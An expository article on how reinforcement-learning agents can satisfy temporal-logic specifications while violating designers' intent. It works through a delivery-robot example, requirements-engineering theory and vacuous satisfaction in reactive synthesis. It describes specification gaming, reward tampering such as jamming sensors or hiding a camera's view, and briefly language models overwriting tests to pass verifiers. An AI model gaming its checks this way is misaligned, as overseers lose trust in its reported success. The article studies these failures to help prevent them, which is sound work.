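# How an agent can satisfy a temporal-logic specification with working detectors and still violate its intent

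## What detectors and temporal formulas each contribute, and where a gap can open

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a reward function scores what happened. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. Someone has to write the reward function, and for many tasks it can't be based only on the current state and action. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which a robot must go to a place and come back. Halfway along the road, the right reward depends on whether the robot is going or returning, and the current state and action don't record that.

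Designers often split a task specification into two layers. The lower layer consists of detectors, which are sensor rules or trained models that each decide whether a simple statement, such as "the door is open", is true at the current step. The upper layer is a temporal-logic formula, or an equivalent automaton, that classifies sequences of those verdicts as successes or failures. A company might test its detectors for months and have a logician check the formula. Its robot can still behave in ways nobody wanted, even when every detector works as it did in the tests and the formula comes out true. The problem arises in the connection between the layers, where the detectors' verdicts become the formula's input.

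### From the world to labels

Atomic propositions are basic true-or-false statements. The labelling function L maps each state of the world (or each transition between states) to the set of propositions that hold there. The trace is the sequence of these sets over one run of the agent.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses an office drawn as a grid, where the agent walks from square to square. Its eight propositions cover coffee, mail, the office, the fragile decorations and four marked places. Labelling is trivial here, because "coffee" holds exactly when the agent stands on a coffee square. But physical robots need detectors, which together approximate L. Some detectors are threshold rules. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) builds its formulas from tests of the form f(s) < c, where s is the state and c a constant.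 For a simulated robot arm, being at the goal meant that the distance to the goal position was below 0.2. Other detectors are neural networks. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car at an intersection, which has to determine from camera and laser data whether a pedestrian is crossing and what colour the light is.

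A temporal formula cannot take account of anything the detectors miss. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) makes this part of the definition: a formula can refer to events in the environment only through labels. Two runs with the same trace therefore get the same verdict, however different they looked to an observer.

### From labels to a verdict

The formulas come from linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. Robots usually train in episodes that end, so much of this work uses the version for finite traces that De Giacomo and Vardi set out in 2013. Number the steps of an episode from 0 to H. A proposition p holds at step i if p is in the label set of that step. Larger formulas use "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and a few temporal operators, for which Bacchiani gives the standard definitions:

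- F φ ("eventually φ") holds at step i if φ holds at some step from i to H.
- G φ ("always φ") holds at step i if φ holds at every step from i to H.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j from i to H, and φ holds at every step from i up to, but not including, j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. F φ is the same as "true U φ", and G φ is the same as ¬F ¬φ, so *DeepDFA* (2026) defines both from a smaller set of operators that includes U. Because traces are finite, "eventually" means before the episode ends, and "always" means at every step until it ends.

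Checking such a formula does not require storing the whole run. As *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes, any finite-trace formula translates into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one set of labels per step and ends in an accepting state exactly when the trace satisfies the formula. A reward machine is such an automaton that also gives rewards on its transitions. In the office grid, Toro Icarte and colleagues reward the agent for bringing coffee to the office without breaking a decoration. Their machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ on the label "coffee". From u₁, the label "office" ends the episode with a reward of 1. In either state, the label for a decoration ends the episode with no reward. The machine's state provides the memory that the there-and-back robot lacked,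 so an agent that bases its choices on both its own position and the machine's state can use ordinary learning algorithms again.

For tasks of fixed length, a simpler way to turn a formula into a reward is to give a reward of 1 at the end if the trace satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that a policy that maximizes this reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. But the formula applies to the trace that the detectors produce, so training maximizes the probability that the detectors' labels satisfy the formula.

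### Why designers keep the layers apart

Temporal formulas are usually favored because they are easy to read. For a warehouse robot that must reach a target location g and avoid obstacles o, Jothimurugan and colleagues write "Eventually g ∧ Always ¬o". To write a reward function for the same task, someone would have to decide how large the penalty for a collision should be relative to the reward for arriving, and when to give each. In their view, reward design mixes up what the agent should accomplish with hints that help it learn, while a formula specifies only what the agent should accomplish. Formulas can also be combined, so two short tasks can be joined in sequence to make a longer one.

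Li, Vasile and Belta proposed temporal formulas as an answer to reward hacking, in which a learning agent collects reward in ways its designers didn't intend. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for each mess it clears up, and so may learn to make messes first. A formula requiring the floor to stay clean at every step would remove that incentive, but only to the extent that the detector for "clean" tracks whether the floor is actually clean, and rewriting the formula cannot improve the detector.

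There is also some doubt about how readable the formulas are. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the work reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a robot planning talk where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to LTL. They then surveyed students of an applied logic course over several years, and 29 researchers who had met LTL before, mostly in formal methods or machine learning. The researchers made errors similar to the students'. Errors were most common in translating English into LTL, which is what people have to do when they write a specification.

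Reuse is a less disputed advantage. The same eight detectors in the office grid work for fetching coffee, delivering mail or visiting the marked places in order, and only the automaton changes. The structure can also carry over from one task to related ones. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) lists this transfer and interpretability as advantages of reward machines.

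A team can also test each detector separately, without waiting for an agent that performs the whole task. Li, Chen and colleagues did this in three simulated environments. They trained classifiers on 2,000 episodes from each and used 100 further episodes to measure precision (the share of positive verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the classifier catches). A random policy generated all of these episodes, so the figures describe accuracy on the states that a random policy tends to reach. A detector's validated region is the set of states on which someone has measured its accuracy. In two of the environments, Li, Chen and colleagues kept training the classifiers during reinforcement learning, using data from the learning policy. A detector that a designer tests once and then freezes doesn't get this correction.

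### A delivery robot

Take an invented example. A robot carries one parcel on a tray from a depot to a customer's door, and its designers have written

F(loaded ∧ F delivered) ∧ G ¬contact

The robot must be loaded at some step, have delivered at that step or a later one, and have no contact at any step. The "loaded" detector is true when the tray's scale reads over 0.5 kg. The "delivered" detector is true when the scale reads zero while the camera's image model detects a parcel at the door. The "contact" detector is true when something presses the bumper, a strip that runs around the robot at shin height.

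On a good run, the depot staff load the robot, it drives along the pavement, and it sets the parcel down at the door. The trace is {loaded}, {loaded}, {delivered}, and the formula is true. The formula is also true on the three bad runs below, and nothing presses the bumper in any of them.

| Run | Step | What happens | Scale | Image model's output | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | Staff put the parcel on the tray | 2 kg | no parcel | {loaded} |
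| | 2 | The edge of the tray brushes a pedestrian, above the bumper | 2 kg | no parcel | {loaded} |
| | 3 | The robot sets the parcel down at the door | 0 kg | parcel | {delivered} |
| Street | 1 | Staff put the parcel on the tray | 2 kg | no parcel | {loaded} |
| | 2 | The parcel slides off into the street | 0 kg | no parcel | { } |
| | 3 | The robot reaches the door, where another parcel already lies | 0 kg | parcel | {delivered} |
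| Shadow | 1 | Staff put the parcel on the tray | 2 kg | no parcel | {loaded} |
| | 2 | At dusk, the robot tips the parcel off at the garden gate | 0 kg | no parcel | { } |
| | 3 | From twelve metres away, the robot turns its camera to a shadow on the doorstep | 0 kg | parcel | {delivered} |

Each bad run is a seam failure. Let D(r) be the trace that the detectors produce on a run r, and let the intent be the set of behaviours that the designers would accept if they inspected what actually happened. A run r is a seam failure if D(r) satisfies the formula, every detector worked as designed, and r lies outside the intent. A detector worked as designed if its sensor was intact, it applied the same rule or ran the same trained model that its builders had tested, and its measured accuracy still holds for the states on which they measured it. A detector can meet these conditions and still give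 a label that is wrong in the everyday sense of the word.

In the pedestrian run, the cause is a definition gap. The designers care about the robot touching people, but the detector measures pressure on a rubber strip. The two are linked by a domain assumption, a claim about the world that connects a measurement to the fact it stands for. Here the assumption is that anything touching the robot also presses the bumper, which is false because the tray sticks out above the bumper. Testing the switch more thoroughly would not reveal this, because the switch can register every press correctly and still miss contact with the tray.

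The street run comes from a combination of states that nobody foresaw. The scale correctly registers an empty tray, and the image model correctly detects a parcel at the door. On every test delivery, the only parcel in sight was the one the robot had brought, so those two facts together meant that it had handed over its load. This could also be called a definition gap, since "delivered" fails to capture delivery, but the two problems call for different kinds of search. A reviewer can find the tray problem in a minute by comparing the word "contact" with a drawing of the robot. To find the street problem, somebody has to imagine a lost parcel and a second parcel on the same trip, though neither is strange by itself.

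The shadow run uses the image model outside the conditions it was validated for. Suppose its builders tested it in daylight from within two metres and found it right 99 times in 100. That figure is still correct for those conditions, but it doesn't apply to a doorstep seen from twelve metres at dusk. Training encourages the robot to stop at the gate, because this saves a trip up the path and training favours policies that get the label "delivered" with less effort, whatever the light.

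The good run and the pedestrian run have identical traces. The street and shadow runs share a trace with each other and with an acceptable delivery in which the robot sets the parcel down at the door while its camera still faces the path, then turns to look. So no formula over these three propositions can reject the bad runs without also rejecting good ones. A repair has to change the detectors, add a proposition, or restrict where the robot may go. Satisfying the formula is evidence of meeting the intent only while the domain assumptions hold in the states the robot reaches.

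### Neighbouring failures

Seam failures belong to a larger family, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In its opening example, which has only one layer, a simulated robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The measurement was accurate, but the domain assumption that a high bottom face means a stacked block was false, much as with the bumper. The word "gaming" suggests that a policy has discovered a loophole, but a seam failure can also happen by accident, as it would if the parcel in the street had simply fallen off.

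A badly written formula can also let a robot violate the designers' intent. If they had written F ¬contact instead of G ¬contact, a robot could knock people over repeatedly and still satisfy the formula with a single collision-free step, even with perfect detectors. To tell this kind of fault from a mismatch between the detectors' labels and their intended meanings, the designers can replace those labels with the ones a fully informed observer would give, using the words as the designers meant them, and evaluate the formula again. The pedestrian run becomes {loaded}, {loaded, contact}, {delivered}, which violates G ¬contact. The street and shadow runs become {loaded}, { }, { }, in which no delivery ever occurs. The formula now rejects all three runs, so it was sound and the fault lay in the mismatch. If a bad run still passes under the observer's labels, the formula is wrong or incomplete.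 The test depends on how clearly the designers knew what they meant. If they meant "contact" to cover only the bumper and forgot about the tray, the specification lacks a clause and the pedestrian run is the formula's fault.

Ordinary random detector error is different again. Parac and colleagues model a detector by two fixed numbers: its sensitivity, the probability that it fires when the event is present, and its specificity, the probability that it stays silent when the event is absent. They work through the case of an office grid with 108 squares, two of them with coffee, and a coffee sensor for which both numbers are 0.99. When the sensor fires, the probability that coffee is really there comes out, by Bayes' rule, as

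(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

So even a very good sensor is wrong about a third of the time when it reports something this rare. An agent can handle this by using a probability instead of a yes or no, and Parac and colleagues show how to learn and use reward machines this way. This approach assumes that error rates do not depend on where the agent goes. The shadow run violates that assumption because the image model is wrong nearly every time at that spot and in that light.

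Checking the same place twice does not help much either. Li, Chen and colleagues describe a mining robot that believes, with probability 0.3, that a square yields gold. If the robot treats each dig as independent evidence, its belief that it has found gold rises to 0.51 after two digs and keeps rising with each further dig. The true probability stays at 0.3, because either all the digs at that square yield gold or none do.

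The remaining possibility is that the agent interferes with the detectors themselves. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward tampering" to mean an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. This includes influencing the information that the reward function receives, but not merely gaming the reward function. A robot that jammed its bumper switch, or hung a photograph of a parcel in front of its camera, would be tampering. The pedestrian and street runs involve no tampering. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models, between overwriting the tests meant to check their code and giving answers that exploit what an intact checker counts as correct.

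The shadow run is closer to tampering, because the robot influences what its camera records, though only by standing where it is allowed to stand and looking at a door it is supposed to look at. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar case in which a simulated hand, trained on human judgments of whether it had grasped an object, learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. They list this as a failure of the learned reward and treat tampering as a separate problem. The shadow run is not tampering either, because the camera, the image model and the wiring are all as the builders left them. Inspecting the hardware would reveal nothing to repair.

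## When a satisfied formula guarantees that the intent is met

Software engineers ran into this problem decades before anyone trained robots on temporal formulas. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave addressed it in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system should achieve. Jackson's keynote *The World and the Machine* (1995) presented some of the ideas, and his paper with Zave, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), set out the full framework. Zave later summarized it by saying that requirements are entirely about the environment.

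### The world, the machine and what links them

The "machine" is the computer with its program, and the "environment" is the part of the world that the machine should affect. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains the difference using a lift. The customer wants the car to come when somebody presses the button, but the program has no direct access to the car's position and can only switch a motor on and off and read sensors in the shaft. Jackson calls the events and states common to the machine and the environment "shared phenomena". A requirement R is a condition on the environment, which may include things the machine can't sense or control directly. A specification S is a condition on the shared phenomena alone, so a programmer can implement it without knowing anything about lifts.

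Since S and R are about different things, S doesn't imply R by itself. Facts about lifts have to fill the gap. In Jackson's example, a floor's sensor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car coasts another 8 inches after the motor goes off. A program that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If W stands for these domain assumptions, the relation is

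W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows from W and S together. (Jackson writes E for the assumptions, and other authors write K or D.) He stresses that R must follow with no further knowledge of the environment. This gives engineers a practical test. They can try to write the deduction out, and any fact they need that isn't yet in W is an assumption nobody has recorded.

Suppose the winding gear wears and the car coasts 12 inches instead of 8, so it stops almost four inches above the floor. Passengers trip, even though the sensor still comes on exactly where it should and the program still cuts the motor at the right moment. Testing the sensor and the program won't reveal the fault, because neither test measures how far the car coasts.

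The false assumption can also concern something further from the machine, as van Lamsweerde shows in *From Worlds to Machines*. A car's computer has to release the handbrake when the driver wants to start. It can't observe what the driver wants, so the designers reason that a driver who wants to start presses the accelerator, which raises the engine speed, and a sensor reports the rise. On a hot day the air conditioner raises the engine speed too, and the brake is released even though nobody has pressed the accelerator. The sensor reading is right and the software follows its rule, but the designers wrongly assumed that the engine speeds up only when somebody presses the accelerator. Van Lamsweerde suspects that a similar error, the belief that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving on the runway, was behind an Airbus landing accident at Warsaw in 1993.

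*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) applies the same distinction to agents built on language models. Sending a control signal meets the specification, but the requirement is that the lift arrives safely. For an agent with detectors and a temporal formula, the labels are shared phenomena, S is "the trace of labels satisfies the formula", and R is the designers' intent. W must contain every claim that connects labels to events, including the false one about the delivery robot's bumper. Testing the switch doesn't test that claim, and neither does checking the formula, which only compares symbols with an English sentence. Testing a learned detector does test claims in W, because people label the test images by what is really on the doorstep, but only for the kinds of scene in the test set.

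According to *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012), Zave and Jackson regard requirements engineering as complete once engineers have found a suitable W and S, after which implementing S is largely a technical matter. Jackson also points out that W must describe the environment as it will be with the machine installed, and that engineers sometimes predict this wrongly. But in reinforcement learning, training both implements S and determines which states the agent will visit, so a team can't finish checking W until it has seen which states the trained policy reaches.

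### When satisfaction carries over

Let D(r) again be the trace that the detectors produce on a run r. Let T(r) be the trace with the fully informed observer's labels in place of the detectors'. The designers know that D(r) satisfies their formula φ and would like to conclude that r lies within the intent. They need two things to be true:

- If D(r) satisfies φ, then T(r) satisfies φ. This depends on the detectors.
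- If T(r) satisfies φ, then r lies within the intent. This depends on whether φ covers everything the designers care about.

If φ has no clause about flowerbeds, the robot can flatten one on its way to the door and still satisfy φ, even with perfect detectors. The rest of this derivation is about the detectors.

The simplest transfer condition is that the detectors and the observer agree on every proposition in φ at every step of r. D(r) and T(r) then match on those propositions throughout the run, and the truth of φ depends only on their values, so D(r) satisfies φ exactly when T(r) does. The detectors can be wrong about states the robot never visits. If an image model mistakes every red car for a parcel, that error doesn't violate the condition on a street without red cars. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee the condition, because a single disagreement at a visited step violates it.

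Full agreement is also more than the designers need. To see which errors matter, rewrite φ so that "not" stands only directly in front of propositions:

- ¬(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) becomes ¬φ₁ ∨ ¬φ₂, and ¬(φ₁ ∨ φ₂) becomes ¬φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂.
- ¬F φ₁ becomes G ¬φ₁, and ¬G φ₁ becomes F ¬φ₁.
- ¬(φ₁ U φ₂) becomes G ¬φ₂ ∨ (¬φ₂ U (¬φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂)). Either φ₂ never happens, or φ₁ fails before φ₂ has happened.

An implication A → B counts as ¬A ∨ B, so A has a negation in front of it even though none is visible. Say that a detector fires falsely when it reports a proposition that the observer would deny, and that it misses when it stays silent on a proposition that the observer would affirm. The one-sided transfer condition is then:

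- The detector of a proposition that appears without a negation never fires falsely.
- The detector of a proposition that appears with a negation never misses.
- The detector of a proposition that appears both ways does neither.

If this holds at every step of r and D(r) satisfies φ, then T(r) satisfies φ too. The proof starts with the smallest parts of the formula, p and ¬p. If an un-negated p is true under the detectors' labels, it is also true under the observer's, because the detector doesn't fire falsely. If ¬p is true under the detectors' labels, it is also true under the observer's, because the detector doesn't miss p. Replacing the detectors' labels with the observer's therefore never makes a true part false, though it can make a false part true.

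The operators ∧, ∨, F, G and U all preserve this property. If F φ₁ held because φ₁ was true at step 40, φ₁ is still true at step 40. If G φ₁ held, φ₁ was true at every step and still is. If φ₁ U φ₂ held, φ₂ was true at some step and φ₁ was true at every step before it, and both remain true at those steps. Applying this argument to each subformula, from the innermost outwards, shows that φ stays true.

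Errors in the other direction make the formula reject some runs that should pass. These errors can slow training, but they can't make the formula accept a bad run. A designer who can adjust a detector's confidence threshold should therefore set it high for "delivered" and low for "contact". The one-sided condition is sufficient but not necessary. If "delivered" fires falsely at the garden gate and the robot still carries the parcel to the door, T(r) satisfies the formula despite the false label.

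The delivery robot's formula was

F(loaded ∧ F delivered) ∧ G ¬contact

and its only negation already stands in front of a proposition. So "loaded" and "delivered" must never fire falsely, and "contact" must never miss. The pedestrian run breaks the condition on "contact", and the street and shadow runs break the condition on "delivered". Misses by "loaded" are harmless here. An envelope of 0.3 kg never reaches the scale's threshold of 0.5 kg, so a perfectly good delivery of that envelope fails the formula, which is a nuisance but not a danger.

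Now suppose the company wants several parcels per trip and changes the first part of the formula:

F loaded ∧ G(loaded → F delivered) ∧ G ¬contact

Here "loaded" appears both with and without a negation. The robot delivers a 2 kg parcel, returns for the envelope and drops it in a hedge. The observer's trace is {loaded}, {delivered}, {loaded}, { }, which violates the formula because no delivery follows the second load. The detectors' trace is {loaded}, {delivered}, { }, { }, which satisfies it. The scale's failure to detect light items has become dangerous, although the scale itself hasn't changed. Designers like to reuse detectors for new tasks, but each new formula can change which detector errors matter.

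The result also extends from single runs to policies. Call a label harmful if it breaks the one-sided condition. A run that satisfies φ under the detectors' labels and contains no harmful label also satisfies φ under the observer's, so for any policy

P(T(r) satisfies φ) ≥ P(D(r) satisfies φ) − P(r contains a harmful label)

If the policy satisfies φ on 95% of runs according to the detectors, and 2% of runs contain a harmful label, the policy actually satisfies φ on at least 93% of runs. The 2% is a rate per run, measured on the runs that this policy produces, but people usually test detectors per image or per reading, on examples that somebody else chose.

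### Errors over a long run

The difference between a rate per step and a rate per run can be very large. Imagine a search robot with the formula F found, looking for an object that isn't there. At each step its detector fires falsely with probability 1%, independently of every other step. The probability that it stays silent for n steps is 0.99ⁿ, so the robot wrongly satisfies "eventually found" with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% after 10 steps, half after 69, and

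1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

after 200. To bring the figure for 200 steps down to 1%, the detector could fire falsely only about once in 20,000 steps. To be 95% confident of that from testing alone, a team would need roughly 60,000 independent examples without the object and not a single false firing among them.

A run that violates a formula such as G ¬contact passes only if the detector misses the contact at every step where it happens. If each miss is independent and has a 1% probability, a contact that lasts three steps goes unnoticed one time in a million. On this calculation, long runs carry a serious risk of a false pass for "eventually" formulas and a much smaller one for "always not" formulas.

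But the calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. When the tray brushes a pedestrian for three steps, the bumper misses the contact each time because nothing presses the rubber, so the probability of missing all three is 1. Dependence also changes the "eventually" case. With an error rate of 1% per step, only 1% of 200-step runs go wrong if one run in a hundred is full of false firings and the others have none, but every run goes wrong if each contains exactly two.

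The detector's error rate depends on which states the agent chooses to visit. Let e(s) be the probability that the detector errs in state s, and d(s) the share of the policy's steps spent there. The error rate that the policy encounters is the sum of d(s) × e(s) over all states. A detector test measures this sum for the tester's distribution of states, but training changes d. Many detectors also always give the same answer to the same input, so e(s) is 0 or 1. An error rate of 1% may then mean that the detector is always wrong in one state out of a hundred. The policy gets a false label only if it visits that state, but it gets one on the first visit, however short the run.

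In Li and colleagues' mining example, a detector error on one square is enough to mislead the robot. One version of the detector reports gold wherever the robot estimates at least a 50% chance of it. This is correct on every square but one, which holds worthless iron pyrite but has an estimated 60% chance of gold. If the robot digs there, its reward machine moves into the state for "has gold". The robot works out each machine state from the previous one, so the mistake persists after it leaves the square. It can then walk to the depot as if it had finished the job, as agents trained with this detector often did. The 87% is therefore a fair estimate only for a robot whose route is unrelated to where its detector errs.

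### Which layer is at fault

One could object that this account is needlessly complicated, because every seam failure is a plain detector failure and the cure is better detectors. On this view, a detector that reports a parcel where there is none is wrong. If it is wrong on a state the robot visits, it was never correct, and its builders just hadn't found the error yet.

The one-sided condition supports this objection. Its contrapositive is that whenever D(r) satisfies φ and T(r) doesn't, at least one detector fired falsely or missed somewhere on the run. All three bad deliveries contain such an error, but it's less clear that the error explains the failure.

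If the designers had named the bumper's label "bumper pressed" instead of "contact", the same switch would have given the right label at every step of the same run, and the fault would lie with the formula rather than the detector. The robot, the street and the pedestrian would be the same, and the designers would still have relied on the same false assumption.

Ladkin, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, rewrites the flight-crew manual's description of the braking system and proposes a naming convention that makes such claims explicit. For each variable that represents a condition in the environment, he advises adding another with the prefix "sensed-". The delivery formula would then be about sensed-contact, and somebody would have to write down separately that sensed-contact holds exactly when contact does, so that a colleague could dispute it. Under the one-sided condition,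 only half of that claim needs defending, namely that sensed-contact holds whenever contact does.

Jackson would disagree with the objector. He describes failures in which the hardware works correctly and the software satisfies its specification, yet the results are not what anyone intended. He blames errors in the requirements, including faulty reasoning about the environment. In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, he argues more broadly that most failures of computer-based systems probably have causes other than a program's failure to meet its formal specification. This is an experienced engineer's judgment about software in general, not a count of cases.

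It's harder to say whether a learned detector is working. A bumper switch has its own specification, which might require it to close under a certain force, but it's much less clear what an image model's specification would look like. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) raises the question of where the vocabulary for one would come from, since the input is an array of pixels and a logical language isn't suited to describing pixels. Without a specification, the available standards are accuracy on a test set and people's judgment of what a picture shows. The objection is strongest here, because anyone who walked up to the door would see that the shadow isn't a parcel.

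Even then, whether the detector has failed depends on which conditions its builders promised to cover. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) separate "valid" failures, which occur under conditions the designers declared admissible, from "spurious" ones, which occur outside them. They tested a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians, varying the weather and the pedestrians' size, clothing and direction. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with small children, people crossing from left to right, or bad weather. The researchers treat extreme fog as a sign that nobody had properly set the limits of the domain. By this standard, the shadow run is a detector failure if the company promised that the model would work at dusk from twelve metres. Otherwise, the fault is an unstated assumption that the robot would only use the model in daylight and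 at close range.

Two diagnoses of the same failure can both be true. In January 1995 NASA's X-31, an experimental aircraft, crashed in California, and the investigators named ice in an unheated air-pressure probe as the root cause. Ladkin observes that such icing is ordinary even on a small aeroplane like his own, and that it led to catastrophe because the probe fed the computerized flight controls directly. The blocked probe was a broken sensor, so this was not a seam failure. But heating the probe and making the control system tolerate a bad reading are both sensible repairs, and different engineers would make them.

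### What each diagnosis tells a designer to repair

Bennaceur and colleagues distinguish three kinds of repair. Engineers can change the implementation, for example with new training data or a different threshold. They can restate the requirement more precisely. Or they can revise the domain assumptions and so make clear where the system's guarantee applies. For the delivery robot, the rival diagnoses suggest quite different work:

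| Run | Blame the detector | Blame the formula | Blame a domain assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Fit touch sensors to the tray | Add a proposition "person within half a metre" and forbid moving while it holds | Narrow the tray until the bumper surrounds it |
| Street | Make "delivered" depend on the parcel's barcode | Require the robot to stay loaded until the delivery | Fit a lid that holds the parcel in place until the robot reaches the door |
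| Shadow | Retrain the image model on distant scenes and poor light | Add propositions "within two metres of the door" and "daylight", and count only deliveries where both hold | Stop work before dusk and use the camera only at close range |

Changing the formula usually takes the least work, but it can look more effective than it is. Suppose the designers respond to the lost parcel by replacing the first part of the formula with F(loaded ∧ (loaded U delivered)). The trace {loaded}, { }, {delivered} now fails, which rules out the street run and the shadow run, but also the acceptable delivery that shares their trace. A robot that trains under the new formula can still exploit the false label by turning the camera to the shadow before it tips the parcel off. This gives {loaded}, {loaded}, {delivered}, the same trace as a good delivery.

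Sometimes no formula is adequate, because the labels lack a distinction that the designers need. In Jackson's lift example, a customer might ask for the lift to cancel a passenger's floor request if that passenger gets out early. This is easy to formalize, but no program can do it with ordinary lift equipment, because the buttons and sensors don't show which passenger pressed which button. Meeting the customer's request requires changing the lift itself.

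Blaming the detector can lead designers to fix the wrong part. For the handbrake, van Lamsweerde suggests accounting for the air conditioner in the release rule, or replacing engine speed with a button or spoken command from the driver. A more accurate engine-speed sensor would not help, because the sensor was already correct. The objector can rightly reply that engine speed was a bad detector of the driver's wish to start, but the designers learn this only by examining the assumption that connected the two.

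The shadow run can therefore fairly be called a detector failure, and more training data might well help there, but that diagnosis is a poor guide to fixing the handbrake or the bumper. It is safer to look for the false assumption, because designers then have to compare the measurement with the fact before they decide which part to change. But a new proposition such as "person within half a metre" needs a detector with its own assumptions, and retraining can take the robot to states it never visited before. For similar reasons, Bennaceur and colleagues check the requirement again after each repair. With a learning agent, that check has to use runs of the retrained policy.

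## Formulas satisfied by avoiding the situations they were written for

All three bad deliveries involved a label that a fully informed observer would dispute. But an agent can also satisfy a formula in an unwanted way when every label is right. Many requirements have the form "if A happens, do B". In logic, such a requirement is true whenever A doesn't happen, so an agent that can prevent A never has to do B. This is called vacuous satisfaction. Some of the clearest examples come from reactive synthesis, in which an algorithm builds a controller directly from a temporal formula.

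### Building a controller from a formula

Synthesis divides the propositions into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the controller sets. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) describes synthesis as a game in which the two sides take turns setting their signals forever. The controller wins if the resulting trace satisfies the formula. A formula is realizable if some controller wins against every sequence of inputs. The synthesis algorithm either returns such a controller or reports that none exists.

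Many useful tasks are realizable only with some help from the environment. Kress-Gazit and Torfah give the example of an arbiter, a device that grants two processes access to a shared resource. It must eventually grant every request, but it may grant nothing while an outside signal is off. If that signal stays off for ever, no arbiter can succeed. The designers can therefore assume that the signal comes on infinitely often, and ask for a controller that satisfies

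assumptions → guarantees

in every environment. These are domain assumptions like those in Jackson's lift example, except that they now stand inside the formula.

The propositions here are signals with exact values, so there are no detector errors. The algorithm also covers every possible controller, including those that exploit a loophole. Synthesis therefore shows what a perfect optimizer could do with perfect labels, but not how often a learning agent would do it.

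### Winning by never granting a request

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, give a short example in which the environment makes requests (r) and the controller makes grants (g):

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

Traces in synthesis never end, so GF r means r happens infinitely often. X φ means φ holds at the next step. φ W ψ ("weak until") means φ holds until ψ does, or forever if ψ never does. So the formula assumes that requests keep coming, and that after each request the environment waits for a grant before making another. Under these assumptions, the controller should grant every request at the next step.

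A controller can satisfy this formula by never granting anything. The formula assumes that the environment keeps making requests and that it waits for a grant before making another. Without grants, the environment can't do both. After its first request, it either makes another, which breaks the second assumption, or waits forever, which breaks the first. An environment that never makes a request also breaks the first. The assumptions are therefore false on every trace without grants, which makes the implication true, so the controller satisfies the formula in every environment.

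Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured, and then injures one in the last few minutes.

Two other simple controllers also satisfy the formula. One makes a grant exactly when a request arrived one step earlier. The other keeps g on permanently, so a grant follows every request even though requests have no effect on it. The designers presumably wanted the controller that responds to requests, but all three satisfy the formula.

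### What plain implication leaves out

Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for a good controller:

- Be correct: fulfil the guarantees whenever the environment fulfils the assumptions.
- Don't be lazy: fulfil the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even when the assumptions fail.
- Never give up: if no controller can enforce the guarantees against every environment, try to fulfil them when the environment permits it.
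- Cooperate: where possible, allow or help the environment to fulfil the assumptions.

They then score the four possible outcomes in several ways. Only the ranking within each column matters.

| Assumptions | Guarantees | Plain implication | Scores that discourage laziness | Scores that encourage cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fulfilled | fulfilled | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| fulfilled | broken | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
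| broken | fulfilled | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| broken | broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Once one request arrives, the controller that never grants ends up in the bottom row. Plain implication gives that outcome the top score, while the cooperative scores rank it last. Plain implication penalizes only one outcome, so it ensures correctness but none of the other goals.

Laziness is a problem even when the controller didn't cause the assumptions to fail. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that has to work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st arrives, the implication is already true, so the system may stop serving planes altogether. The same example illustrates the goal "never give up". The system might cope with far more than 100 planes unless they all signal an emergency together, but an algorithm that considers only the worst case will report that the task is unrealizable.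 Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches, including plain implication, and found none that met all four of their goals.

### Detecting vacuous satisfaction

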